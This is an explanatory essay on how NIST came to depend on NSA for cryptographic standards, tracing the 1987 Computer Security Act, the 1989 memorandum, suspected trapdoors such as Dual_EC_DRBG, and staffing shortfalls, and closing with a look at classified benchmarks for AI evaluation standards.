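# How civilian standards bodies come to depend on security agencies for technical content, and whether AI evaluation standards will too

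## What do civilian standards bodies and security agencies do, and when does one depend on the other?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a civilian agency within the US Department of Commerce. It publishes rules for how federal offices encrypt, sign and check their data, and software makers around the world follow many of the same rules. In 2014, a panel of outside experts reviewed this work, and NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published their individual assessments in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. One panel member, the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest, found "just a handful of cryptographers" at NIST. He wrote that the National Security Agency (NSA) employs the largest group of cryptographers in the world. The NSA helps to protect American communications and also gathers intelligence by intercepting other people's.

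So when this small office has to publish a standard on a subject its staff only partly understand, the best-informed people it can ask work for an agency that might gain from a flaw in the standard. NIST may be able to check their advice, or it may have to accept it unchecked. The same problem could now arise outside cryptography, because US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives NSA a classified role in benchmarking artificial intelligence (AI) models, and civilian standards in that field are still new.

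### Standards, and why voluntary ones bind

A technical standard is a document that sets out how to make, do or measure something, so that different people do it the same way. *Standard* (2013), an entry in the online technical dictionary Electropedia, adds that the document must rest on consensus and that a recognised body must approve it. Neither condition concerns where the technical content comes from. Technical content here means the algorithms, constants, test items, thresholds and threat assessments in a standard, and the reasons for them. A committee can agree unanimously on content that one member supplied and nobody else examined. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the 2014 panel, told the Visiting Committee that standards committees will often accept a proposal with a single strong-willed backer if it "seems harmless".

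Civilian standards bodies differ mainly in who takes part:

- NIST writes Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) and guidelines for the US government's civilian computer systems.
- The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) writes standards for telephone networks, radio and computer security, largely through its member companies.
- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through one national body per country.
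- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols of the internet, and people join its working groups as individuals.

Most of what these bodies publish is formally voluntary. NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency, and according to its account of its own procedures (NIST, 2016), FIPS are mandatory only for federal systems outside national security. But federal purchasing gives manufacturers a reason to comply. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, independent laboratories test a product's encryption component against a federal standard, and the programme reviews their results. Federal agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated component as if it were unencrypted. Cisco, which makes network equipment, acknowledges that it has to meet the standard to sell to federal agencies. Few manufacturers want to build one product for the government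 and another for everyone else, so products that meet the federal standard are also sold to customers who have no legal duty to use them.

(NIST runs the validation programme jointly with a branch of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Even the certification of civilian products, in other words, has a security agency on one side of it.)

Other standards bodies also borrow from NIST. According to NIST, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which it adopted in 2001, appears in an ISO standard, is the preferred cipher for wireless networks and is compulsory in version 1.2 of the IETF protocol that secures web traffic. NIST staff told the 2014 panel that a standard can stay in working systems for a significant time after they retract it. A technical mistake in a NIST standard can therefore spread widely and be hard to remove.

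### What goes into a cryptographic standard

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NIST's predecessor published in 1977, has a 56-bit key. According to Felten, the length first proposed was 64 bits, and removing eight bits made a search through all the keys 2⁸, or 256, times shorter.

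The keys come from a random number generator. In software, the generator is usually a fixed procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits that look random, which cryptographers call pseudorandom. An attacker who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however good the cipher. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. It should be infeasible to work back from the fingerprint to the file, or to find two files with the same fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on hash functions because the signer signs the fingerprint instead of the whole document.

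Any of these components can contain a trapdoor, a hidden property that lets whoever knows a secret defeat the design. Ordinary product testing will not find one. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that the Visiting Committee's chairman wanted NIST to handle security standards as reliably as it handles the calibration of torque wrenches for helicopters, and called the job "mission impossible". He was talking about resources, but the tasks also differ in kind, because a cipher has no equivalent of the known force against which a technician can check a wrench.

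Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium and another member of the panel, told the Visiting Committee that tests of function and speed cannot establish that a design is secure. For ciphers and hash functions, the evidence comes from many researchers trying and failing to break the design over a long period, together with proofs that particular attacks will not work. Some larger constructions have mathematical proofs of security, but each proof holds only within a model that may not fit real use, and some published proofs have turned out to be wrong. A design can withstand every publicly known attack and still have a weakness known only to its author. A standards body therefore most needs people who know how to break designs.

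### The dual mission

NSA employs many such people. NSA says it dates from 1952 and belongs to both the Department of Defense and the US intelligence community. The mission statement in its *Mission & Values* groups signals intelligence, which means intercepting and reading communications, with cybersecurity, which means stopping others from doing so, and calls both cryptology. Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) has the same dual mission of interception and protection, and its National Cyber Security Centre carries out the protective work.

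NIST (1991) told US federal offices that NSA secures "national security systems", meaning those that hold classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons, while NIST sets standards for the rest. NSA has also worked to protect commercial networks, and *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) traces two decades of those efforts.

An agency that breaks codes learns which designs fail, and it can keep that knowledge secret. In the 1970s the designers of DES changed some of its internal tables after advice from NSA, and nobody explained why, so outsiders suspected a trick. Well after DES was published, academic researchers discovered an attack called differential cryptanalysis and realised that the new tables protected DES against it. Steven Lipner of Microsoft recounted this history for the Visiting Committee.

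Security agencies can also use the same knowledge offensively. Felten argued that signals intelligence can benefit from weak standards, especially where few people outside the agency know of the weakness. He cited a document leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that describes a programme to influence standards for commercial encryption.

In a reply reproduced by the online digest PRIVACY Forum, NSA argued that planting weaknesses in codes for US government use would defeat its mission of protecting that government. Curtis Dukes, who ran NSA's protective directorate, told FCW (2016) that the agency "does not intentionally weaken cryptographic standards" and that his directorate had a "huge dependence" on them. This argument has some merit, because NSA approves a subset of NIST's algorithms for information up to Top Secret.

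The answer is much less convincing, though, if only NSA can exploit the weakness. Rivest pointed out that such a standard could appear to serve both halves of the mission by keeping everyone else out and letting NSA in. But NSA might not be able to keep the secret, and Felten held that every trapdoor then suspected in a NIST standard would, if real, also have made users less secure against criminals and foreign services.

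Ellen Richey, a senior risk officer at Visa, treated the problem as a compliance question in her report to the Visiting Committee. She wrote that NSA's dual mission creates an appearance of impropriety whether or not anyone misbehaves, and she suggested controls such as independent review of a conflicted party's contributions. She understood that NSA might be considering some separation of duties. Two years later, the agency instead merged its offensive and defensive organisations, though Dukes said in FCW's *Official* (2016) that industry could still trust its guidance.

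### Three tests of dependence

The Visiting Committee said that NIST may seek NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted", either through its own staff or with the help of outside cryptographers. It also urged more use of open competitions, in which outsiders submit designs and attack one another's before NIST chooses. These recommendations yield three tests for technical content that an agency supplies: whether the standards body can check it, whether it can get it elsewhere, and whether it can refuse it. A body that fails one test depends on the agency in that respect, and a body that fails all three has to accept the agency's content unchecked.

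Standards bodies often check only part of the technical content they get from security agencies. One of NIST's digital signature methods uses elliptic curves, and NIST recommends fifteen that NSA generated. For the pseudorandom curves among them, NSA picked seeds, and a procedure based on a hash function turned each seed into a curve. NIST confirmed that the seeds produce the curves, but it had no way to verify how NSA chose the seeds or how many it tried first. Felten calculated that if one apparently sound curve in a million had a flaw known only to NSA, the agency would need about a million tries, on average, to find a seed that produced such a curve. He knew of no evidence that NSA had this knowledge, and Preneel reported that most experts believe the curves have no trapdoor.

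Hash functions illustrate the test of whether content is available elsewhere. NSA designed the early members of NIST's Secure Hash Algorithm family and gave no design criteria for them, so anyone who wanted a hash function from that family had to use NSA's work. NIST then held an open competition, which Keccak, a European design, won. Keccak became SHA-3, giving users an alternative to NSA's designs.

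NSA once recommended a method called RMAC for detecting altered messages, but NIST withdrew the proposal after critics objected. If NSA had held a veto, expertise alone would not have let NIST do this. Refusing NSA can be hard even without a veto, and Lipner warned NIST's staff against deferring to people at NSA because of personal relationships or differences in rank.

Consultation by itself passes all three tests. US law requires NIST to consult NSA, and NIST reports that technical staff from the two agencies meet every month, but a body can take advice regularly and still be free to drop it, as NIST did with RMAC. By contrast, the correction that turned the first Secure Hash Algorithm into SHA-1 came from NSA, which never released the technical reason, and Rivest was unsure whether anyone at NIST ever knew it. The correction improved the algorithm, but if nobody at NIST understood it,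 NIST was still dependent, because its staff could not have told a helpful change from a harmful one.

Capture differs from dependence. A captured body serves someone else's interests instead of those it exists to serve, even if it has all the expertise it needs. In the 1990s NIST issued the Escrowed Encryption Standard, under which two government agencies held parts of a master key so that investigators with a court order could decrypt a user's calls. NSA and the FBI promoted the scheme, and industry and some members of Congress opposed it. The standard favored investigators' access over users' secrecy, which comes close to capture, though it could also be called government policy, since the government proposed it openly.

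Sabotage is the deliberate planting of a weakness. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the NSA that Felten and Rivest both judged highly likely to contain a trapdoor. Sabotage does not require dependence, but a standards body that cannot check the technical content it receives is easier to deceive and will find it harder to prove the deception afterwards.

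### AI evaluation and classified content

An AI model evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, or how safely it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. An AI evaluation standard is an agreed method for such measurements, including the test items, the scoring and the thresholds at which a result has consequences. The US government's civilian body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. Test items are like the constants in a cryptographic standard in that most people who rely on the result never look at them, and a poor choice can make the result meaningless.

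Evaluators often keep test items private, because a developer could otherwise train a model on the answers. Classification is a stricter legal status, under which a government forbids disclosing information on the ground that this would harm national security. To see classified information, a person needs a job-related reason and a clearance, which is official permission granted after a background investigation. In a classified benchmark, the items, the scoring or the pass mark are classified. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark to set the threshold of cyber capability above which an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model".

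Classification affects the checking test because it limits who can do the checking. When NIST's staff lack the knowledge to assess something, they can normally turn to university and industry researchers, but most of those researchers have no clearance. NIST's staff can check classified content only if they hold clearances and the agency shows them the material. NIST was already relying on classified work in the 1990s. In 1991, it gave "classified threat assessment" as its example of the expertise it drew from NSA. A few years later, the Escrowed Encryption Standard relied on a cipher that was then secret, and NIST left the technical details out of the published text.

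## What must NIST take from NSA under US law and their agreements?

US law requires NIST to consult NSA but not to adopt its recommendations. NIST's clearest promise to accept NSA's judgements unchecked is in a memorandum the two agencies signed in 1989. In several of the best-known cases, NIST deferred to NSA although neither the law nor the memorandum required it to.

### Congress gives the job to the civilian body

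NIST's role in federal computer standards goes back to the Brooks Act of 1965. The Act was mainly about how the government buys computers, but it also gave the Department of Commerce a part in setting common standards for them. NIST, which was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, did the technical work.

In 1984 President Reagan gave NSA the lead on computer security through National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive put NSA in control of all government systems that held "sensitive but unclassified" information, according to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a short history by a privacy group critical of NSA. A second directive, from the national security adviser John Poindexter, extended NSA's authority to computers outside the government. EPIC also obtained an internal NSA memorandum in which an assistant to the agency's director wrote that NSA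 had "engineered" NSDD-145 and that it removed the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, from the field.

Congress reversed the arrangement with the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which became law in January 1988. The Act made the civilian bureau responsible for security standards for federal systems that hold sensitive unclassified information, meaning information whose loss or misuse could harm the national interest, federal programmes or personal privacy. It did not cover national security systems.

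Congress gave NSA a role in this work but let NIST decide how large it should be. NIST "shall draw upon" NSA's computer security guidelines, but only to the extent that NIST determines they suit sensitive unclassified information. Under the Act's statement of purpose, NIST is to use NSA's advice and work products "where appropriate". Congress also authorised NIST, but did not require it, to coordinate closely with NSA and several other agencies so that civilian standards would be compatible with those for classified systems wherever feasible.

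The Secretary of Commerce received the power to issue standards, and NSA had no veto over them. The President could disapprove or modify a standard but could not delegate that power, and Congress had to be notified promptly if he used it.

### The memorandum of 1989

Fourteen months later, in March 1989, NSA's director, Vice Admiral W. O. Studeman, and NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum of understanding on how to carry out the Act. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* described the memorandum's aim as stronger protection for the information on thousands of federal computers. The memorandum, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier reprinted in full, departs from the Act on several points (Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*).

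| Subject | Act of 1987 | Memorandum of 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board on computer security | Commerce appoints at least one member from NSA | NIST appoints at least one member whom NSA's director nominates |
| NSA's security guidelines | NIST uses them as far as it finds them suitable | Same rule |
| NSA's ratings of computer systems | No provision | NIST recognises them "without requiring additional evaluation" |
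| Telecommunications security | No separate rule; NSA's help "where appropriate" | NIST draws on NSA's expertise and products "to the greatest extent possible" |
| Cryptography | No separate rule | NIST requests NSA's assistance on all matters |
| Security plans of other federal agencies | NIST and NSA each receive them for advice and comment | NIST and NSA review them jointly |
| Disagreements | The President may overrule a standard and Congress is told | Either agency may appeal, and work stops until the issue is resolved |

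NSA promised to supply technical guidelines, do research and answer NIST's requests for help with cryptography. It would also assess the threat from hostile intelligence services for any federal agency or contractor that asked. The two agencies would exchange research plans every year and updates on projects every quarter. Either could leave the agreement on six months' notice.

On 4 May 1989 Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified about the memorandum before a House subcommittee. He said NIST appeared to have "granted NSA more than the consultative role envisioned in the act" (Socolar 1989, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*). He acknowledged that officials might be able to explain the doubtful clauses, but he wanted any explanation written into the memorandum.

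### Ratings, products and research

NSA ran a programme that examined computer systems and rated how far users could trust them to protect information. Under the memorandum, NIST would recognise those ratings without evaluating the systems itself. Socolar warned that this could be read as requiring NIST to stop evaluating systems that handle sensitive information and to defer to NSA's standards.

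The clause spared NIST from repeating NSA's tests, which would have been the costly duplication Congress had asked it to avoid. But Congress had also left NIST to judge whether NSA's guidelines suited civilian needs. By promising to recognise every rating in advance, NIST gave up its ability to check and judge this one kind of technical content.

The clause on telecommunications is less absolute. An agency that uses help "where appropriate" can decide that it wants none. An agency that must use it "to the greatest extent possible" starts from the other side's work and needs a reason to depart from it. (It still has some room, since someone has to decide what is possible.)

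Socolar accepted that NSA could do cryptographic research and that NIST could ask for its help, but he was troubled that the memorandum listed research programmes for NSA and none for NIST. He questioned whether NIST's own research would be as broad as Congress intended. The Act also made NIST responsible for finding out where federal systems holding sensitive information were vulnerable, and he was concerned that the memorandum did not explain how NSA's threat assessments would fit with that work.

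### The working group and the route for disputes

The most contested clauses set up a Technical Working Group of six federal employees, three chosen by each agency, with people from other agencies joining as necessary. Before public disclosure, the group had to review "all matters regarding technical systems security techniques to be developed" for sensitive federal systems and make sure they were consistent with national security.

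If the agencies could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce. The issue could then go to the President through the National Security Council. Nobody was to act on it in the meantime, and the memorandum set no time limit for the later stages.

The procedure formally treats the agencies alike, but a deadlock hurts whichever side wants to publish, which would normally be NIST. NSA could not use the procedure to make NIST adopt anything, but it could delay a project for a long time by declining to agree. Socolar made this point about delay and also a constitutional one. Congress had provided for the President to overrule standards openly, with notice to two committees. The memorandum gave him a way to stop or change a standard before the Secretary of Commerce had issued it, in which case Congress might never hear of it.

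NIST relied on the words "to be developed" in its defence, telling GAO that the clause covered only proposed research in new areas and gave the working group no power to approve standards. According to NIST, whose account to GAO is the only source for NSA's side, NSA had raised national security concerns that NIST found compelling, and it wanted a way to resolve them before projects began.

NIST's reading is possible, but it seems at least as natural to read review "prior to public disclosure" as review of work that is nearly ready to publish. Socolar answered that the narrower reading did not remove the problem, because NSA would still have a significant role in functions Congress had given to NIST and could delay a project NIST considered justified.

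EPIC went further and said that the memorandum "purported to transfer back to NSA" the authority that Congress had given to NIST. The memorandum could not actually transfer that authority, because two agency directors cannot repeal a statute. Socolar noted that it did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, and he thought NIST and the Secretary might still keep firm control despite its wording.

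NIST continued to describe the relationship in the Act's terms. In its 1991 bulletin to federal offices, NIST wrote that it drew on NSA's expertise "as appropriate", and it asked offices to bring questions about unclassified systems to NIST first. A classified presidential directive of July 1990 had already made NSA's director the national manager for the security of national security systems.

### What happened inside the working group

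The working group's record does not support Socolar's hope. *Dueling over DUAL_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) reconstructs the group's disputes, partly from interviews with officials. NIST's members wanted the federal digital signature standard to include RSA, a method industry already used, but NSA's members opposed it. Kammer, who had signed the memorandum for NIST, sided with NSA's members against his own staff, and in 1994 NIST adopted a different method that NSA supported.

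NSA's members also prevailed over NIST's on the Escrowed Encryption Standard, the scheme that let investigators with a court order decrypt calls. NIST adopted the standard in February 1994, although only two of the 320 public comments it received were favourable. Few outsiders knew that NIST's staff had argued against NSA's position, so to cryptographers NIST seemed to have stopped listening.

The signature decision is hard to explain by the memorandum alone. Kammer deferred to NSA's recommendation, though the memorandum did not require him to and the dispute procedure let NIST take its case to the Secretary of Commerce. The procedure may well have influenced him, since the head of a small agency has reason to avoid a dispute that could reach the White House, but that is a guess about his motives.

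The choice of people seems to have mattered too. Under the memorandum, NSA's contact for the group was its deputy director for information security, a post on the protective side of the agency, but NSA filled it with someone from signals intelligence. In September 1997 Brian Snow, the technical director of NSA's protective directorate, became co-chair of the group, which Kostyuk and Landau treat as a significant change. A year later NIST added RSA to the signature standard. The memorandum had not changed, so its wording cannot explain the different outcomes, but NSA's priorities and US export policy were also shifting in those years.

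### The duty to consult since 2002

Congress rewrote this part of the law in 2002 through the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA). The present version is section 278g-3 of title 15, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Computer standards program*. When NIST develops standards and guidelines for federal information security, it must consult other agencies, "including, but not limited to":

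- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Departments of Defense and Energy
- NSA
- the Government Accountability Office (GAO's present name)
- the Secretary of Homeland Security

The stated purposes of the consultation are to improve security without needless duplication and to ensure that civilian standards are "complementary" with those for national security systems. NIST must also give the public a chance to comment.

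NIST must now consult NSA, whereas in 1987 Congress only authorised it to coordinate with the agency. But NIST's duty to use NSA's work is weaker, because it is no longer instructed to draw on NSA's guidelines. It must instead evaluate the practices developed for national security systems and assess whether civilian agencies could apply them, and it is free to conclude that they could not.

The section has no rule on whether NIST may decline NSA's advice. But it gives NSA no power of approval, and finished standards go to the Secretary of Commerce, so the natural reading is that NIST may listen and then disagree. NIST reads it much the same way. In a 2014 statement, NIST described the purpose of the consultation as coordination and the avoidance of conflicting standards. Two years later, in procedures revised after criticism from its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST wrote that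 the final decision about the content of a cryptographic standard "rests with NIST". NSA could still object that a proposed standard was not "complementary" with its own, but the section gives it no way to enforce the objection.

The law requires more than consultation on one subject. NIST must develop its guidelines for identifying national security systems "in coordination with" NSA. These guidelines help determine which systems fall outside NIST's authority, so NSA has some influence over the limits of that authority.

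Congress replaced much of FISMA in 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, but it changed only the cross-references to definitions in this section of the Code. *It's not you, it's me*, an article by the digital rights group Access Now, reported that the House had passed an amendment that year to remove the requirement that NIST consult NSA. Representative Alan Grayson proposed another that year, which would have barred spending on consultation between the two agencies. Neither ended the duty, and the Code, with amendments up to August 2022, still names NSA.

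### Which memorandum is in force?

NIST and NSA signed a second memorandum in 2010. Access Now said it added six agreements that extended the working group's purpose and increased NSA's role, and highlighted two of them. One has NIST draw on NSA's cybersecurity expertise "to the greatest extent possible", and the other has NIST consult NSA on all matters of cryptography for uses outside national security.

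Neither is as new as Access Now suggested. The first repeats a phrase from the 1989 telecommunications clause, but apparently applies it more widely, since cybersecurity covers more than telecommunications. The second closely resembles the 1989 promise to request NSA's assistance on all cryptographic matters, and "consult" is, if anything, milder. Access Now did not address whether the promise to recognise NSA's ratings survived, though that was the clause that most clearly took a decision away from NIST.

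After the Snowden disclosures, NIST publicly posted its memorandum with NSA and began re-evaluating the terms (NIST, 2014). The following February, NIST (2015) promised a revised version that would reflect its own mission and its need for enough expertise to decide independently. NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016), a web page last updated in August 2025, still lists a memorandum with NSA but gives no year for it. It is therefore uncertain whether the agencies completed the revision. If they did not, the 2010 memorandum still governs their relationship.

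### Consulting, accepting and deferring

A statute requires NIST to consult NSA whenever NIST writes security standards for federal systems, and only Congress can remove that requirement.

The statute does not require NIST to accept what NSA offers. NIST did make a promise about ratings in 1989, but it could end the underlying agreement with six months' notice. The phrase "to the greatest extent possible" comes closer to a duty to accept than ordinary consultation does, but NIST agreed to that term too and could seek to renegotiate it.

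Much of NIST's apparent obligation to NSA is therefore habit. The section requires consultation but does not set how often, so the monthly meetings between technical staff are the agencies' own arrangement. No statute required Kammer to overrule his staff on RSA, or NIST to recommend elliptic curves without knowing how NSA had chosen the seeds. Felten told the 2014 review, in a passage that FCW quoted, that NIST "must not defer to NSA on security-relevant decisions", and existing law already allowed NIST to follow that advice.

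## How does a shortage of money and staff turn advice into dependence?

The law lets NIST reject NSA's advice, but that freedom is of little use unless NIST has enough experts to judge the advice.

Advice can turn into dependence gradually. Congress gives a civilian standards body more work than its staff can do. A security agency offers free expert help, and the body accepts because it would otherwise publish late or drop the project. The agency's experts write the hardest parts, while the body's own staff edit the text without having worked through the mathematics. Outside researchers could check those parts, unless the reasons for them are classified. As long as the help keeps coming, the body has little reason to train or hire its own specialists, so it needs help with the next standard too.

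Economists call the underlying problem information asymmetry, which means that one side of a transaction knows much more about the goods than the other. A buyer who cannot judge the goods has to trust the seller's reputation or insist on proof. Free advice makes this worse, since nobody has to justify paying for it. Research on regulatory capture describes something similar: regulators who get most of their information from one source can come to see problems as that source does, without any bribery or bad faith. (It need not happen, as the opposition of NIST's staff over RSA showed.)

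### More duties than people

NIST's Computer Security Division does most of the agency's work on cryptographic standards. *The National Institute for Standards and Technology Computer Security Division* (2004) traces the division's finances back to 1987 and its staffing back to 1994. The report is by the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which Congress created to advise NIST, and the board was openly arguing for more money.

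| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | Budget in 2000 prices ($ million) | Share paid by other agencies | Full-time staff or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 31% | – |
| 1992 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 47% | – |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 33% | 39 |
| 1997 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 41% | 39 |
| 2000 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 18% | 48 |
| 2001 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 10% | 48 |
| 2003 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 33% | 53 |
| 2004 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 36% | 53 |

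The division's budget grew sevenfold after inflation between 1987 and 2004. The board acknowledged this but complained that the division's work had grown faster. In late 2002, Congress passed two laws on computer security, including FISMA, and gave NIST new duties without appropriating money for them. Civilian agencies had to follow the division's guidelines, and the board pointed out that they were spending about $2 billion a year on computer security. The division's budget was less than one per cent of that.

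Staff numbers rose much more slowly than the budget, by about a third in the ten years to 2004. The budget's jump in 2001 came mostly from a $5 million grants programme and two other new projects, and much of that money was gone a year later. The division employed slightly fewer people that year than the year before. Managers can hardly offer cryptographers long-term jobs with funding that may last only a year.

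There is no equivalent table for NSA's protective side because the US government keeps the agency's budget and headcount secret. The difference in scale is still clear from what each agency thought it needed. In 2014 Rivest told NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that NIST should have at least two cryptographers for every cryptographic standard, and suggested a first target of about 40. The whole division, which also handles product testing and management guidance, employed 39 people in 1997.

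### Borrowed authors

The simplest way for a standards body to cope with a shortage of experts is to write the standard with another organization's experts. A joint team of NIST and NSA staff wrote NIST's guidelines on how two parties can agree on a secret key (Special Publication 800-56, parts A and B). Rivest thought NIST should easily have been able to write them alone and ask NSA for a review at most.

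Joint authorship makes NIST dependent only if its own staff on the team don't understand the whole text. Preneel had no time to study these guidelines but knew of no sign that anything was wrong with them. Rivest's objection was about NIST's capacity. NIST's staff have to solve the problem themselves before NSA can review their draft, but they can leave the difficult parts to NSA's people when the two agencies write it together.

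NIST has also adopted finished NSA designs. Key Wrap is an NSA method for encrypting one secret key with another, and it has no mathematical proof of security. NIST's staff examined it and found an attack, but the attack was impractical. Preneel reported that faster methods with proofs existed and that NIST kept NSA's design mainly because products already used it. NIST could partly check Key Wrap and could have replaced it, so its dependence on NSA was fairly mild.

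### Other agencies' money

Other federal agencies provided between a tenth and a half of the division's budget, paying NIST to work on their particular problems. These payments fell by more than half between 1998 and 2000, then more than doubled between 2002 and 2003.

The Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board thought some of this work was healthy because it gave NIST's staff practical problems to solve. But it considered the money a poor foundation because it was unpredictable and served the paying agency's needs rather than everyone's. The board did not name the agencies that paid, so its figures cannot establish whether NSA was buying influence. The more likely harm is indirect, because staff who spend a third of their time on other agencies' projects have less time to check what NSA contributes to NIST's own standards.

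### Reasons that outsiders cannot see

Classification shuts out the university and industry researchers who might otherwise check a design for nothing.

GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) found that NIST and NSA held mainly classified meetings to discuss algorithms for public-key standards, which cover methods that use a pair of matched keys, one of them public. Because of this secrecy, federal agencies spent years on a proposal before anyone outside could comment. NSA worked for more than three years on the system behind the Escrowed Encryption Standard before the government asked for public comments in June 1993. By then, fixing a basic fault would have meant discarding years of work.

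NIST staff attended such meetings, so secrecy did not shut them out completely. In other cases, though, they did not get the reasons either. Lipner reported that NSA had assured NIST that the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG came from a secure, classified process. NIST could not repeat that process, so it could only decide whether to believe NSA.

### Contributions without names

NIST told the 2014 reviewers that some of NSA's comments on draft standards were not in the public record. Standards usually acknowledged NSA's involvement in their opening pages but did not always name the individual contributors. NIST explained that NSA has to clear such text before publication, and there was not always time to wait. NIST said it would now require every standard to acknowledge all of NSA's contributions and authorship, which FCW also reported.

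Hiding which parts of the text NSA wrote weakens outside review. A cryptographer with a free week would sensibly spend it on the parts that came from an agency with a dual mission, but can't if the draft doesn't identify them. Withholding the names of NSA employees doesn't cause this problem, and there is nothing sinister about an intelligence agency wanting to protect them.

The reviewers ran into the same difficulty when they asked for NIST's correspondence with NSA. NIST replied that NSA had to review it first, on a timetable NIST did not control. Felten, Preneel and Rivest all submitted their assessments without seeing the correspondence.

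### Deadlines and reputation

Felten found that NIST's employees were short of time and split between many projects. When NIST worked on random number generators, it had nobody on staff with expertise in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Dual_EC_DRBG. He concluded that this was partly why NIST deferred to NSA on that design, while its own staff spent their limited time on designs closer to what they knew.

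This was a fairly natural way to divide the work. NSA's advice on DES had turned out to be good, and busy people usually check a stranger's work before that of a colleague with an excellent record. But the reason to check NSA's work was its motives, and a good record is much weaker evidence of motive than of skill.

The advisory board had already asked in 2004 for money for the project that would later embarrass NIST most, its standards for random number generation. The board called the project "extremely important" in a chapter on work that NIST needed money to carry out.

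Outside reviewers were also short of time. Preneel thought that NIST had published so many cryptographic documents in 15 years that researchers had grown tired of following them, and that some of the documents had probably received too little scrutiny. NIST had approved 14 ways of using a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size chunks, and members of the 2014 panel asked whether it needed them all. NIST had caused some of the shortage itself and could have reduced the reviewers' load by publishing less.

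### Skills that NIST did not build

According to GAO, NIST began to develop a public-key standard in 1982 but stopped because NSA asked it to. Seven years later it tried again and requested NSA's help under the 1989 memorandum. The signature standard it proposed in 1991 used an algorithm that NSA had developed. Nobody can know what the abandoned project would have produced, but seven more years of work on public-key methods would surely have left NIST better able to write the later standard itself.

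Something similar happened with elliptic curves, which NIST added to its signature standard in 2000 using curves that NSA had generated. NIST did not need deep knowledge of the subject because NSA had done the hard part, and NIST still had no specialist in the subject when it considered Dual_EC_DRBG a few years later.

These two cases fit the idea that steady help discourages a standards body from building its own skills, but they do not prove it. NIST might have lacked the money to hire a specialist even if NSA had offered no help. The pattern can also be reversed, since Felten understood that NIST had an elliptic-curve expert by 2014.

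### How NIST gave up NIAP

The clearest case of dependence through lack of money is a product-testing programme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which NIST and NSA set up in 1997. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), it was meant to increase buyers' confidence in commercial security products. Accredited laboratories test each product against the Common Criteria, a set of evaluation rules that the United States shares with Canada and many European countries. A document called a protection profile lists the security requirements for each type of product, such as a firewall, so whoever writes the profile decides what counts as secure enough.

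NIST took a full part in NIAP at first. The Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board reported that by 2004 NIST did little more than accredit the laboratories and contribute to some profiles independently of NIAP. NSA had taken on the rest. In October 2004, FCW's *Budget puts squeeze on computer security research* reported that budget limits had forced NIST to hand the programme over to NSA.

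A task force of government and industry members had already concluded in April 2004 that NIAP was concentrating on the needs of the intelligence community and that NIST had essentially no representation left. Most customers did not need the higher assurance that classified systems require. David Wilson of Xacta, a security software company, told FCW that a better-funded NIST might have worked with other industries to make the profiles more relevant to them.

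The board called it "admirable" that NSA had stepped in, and none of these critics accused the agency of seizing the programme or weakening a product. But civilian buyers lost a say in the requirements and ended up with profiles written for an organisation that faces different threats and can afford more protection. A security agency can act in good faith and still shape a civilian programme against the interests of its users.

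But money was not quite as decisive as the board suggested. FCW reported that some analysts saw no evidence that tight budgets had held back NIST's security work. By the board's own figures, the division had more to spend in 2003 than when it helped to found NIAP in 1997, even after inflation. It could have stayed in NIAP if it had given up something else. It apparently ranked NIAP below the new duties it was given in 2002, knowing that NSA would keep the programme going.

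### Staffing in 2026

NIST's resources have since come under much heavier pressure. Kevin Stine, who directs the Information Technology Laboratory, briefed the same advisory board in early 2026. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported that his laboratory "has a headcount of 289" and lost about 89 employees over the previous year. The present tense suggests that 289 people remained after the loss. In that case the laboratory had shrunk from about 378, or by nearly a quarter. If 289 was the earlier figure, only about 200 were left and the loss was closer to a third. (The Computer Security Division is only one part of this laboratory, so neither number is comparable with the division's 53 people in 2004.)

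NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions since January 2025. A spending bill then before Congress would have cut another $13 million from its laboratory programme, and Stine called the bill's figures "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen. He said the laboratory was focusing on a narrower set of priorities, with emerging technologies and the administration's goals at the top.

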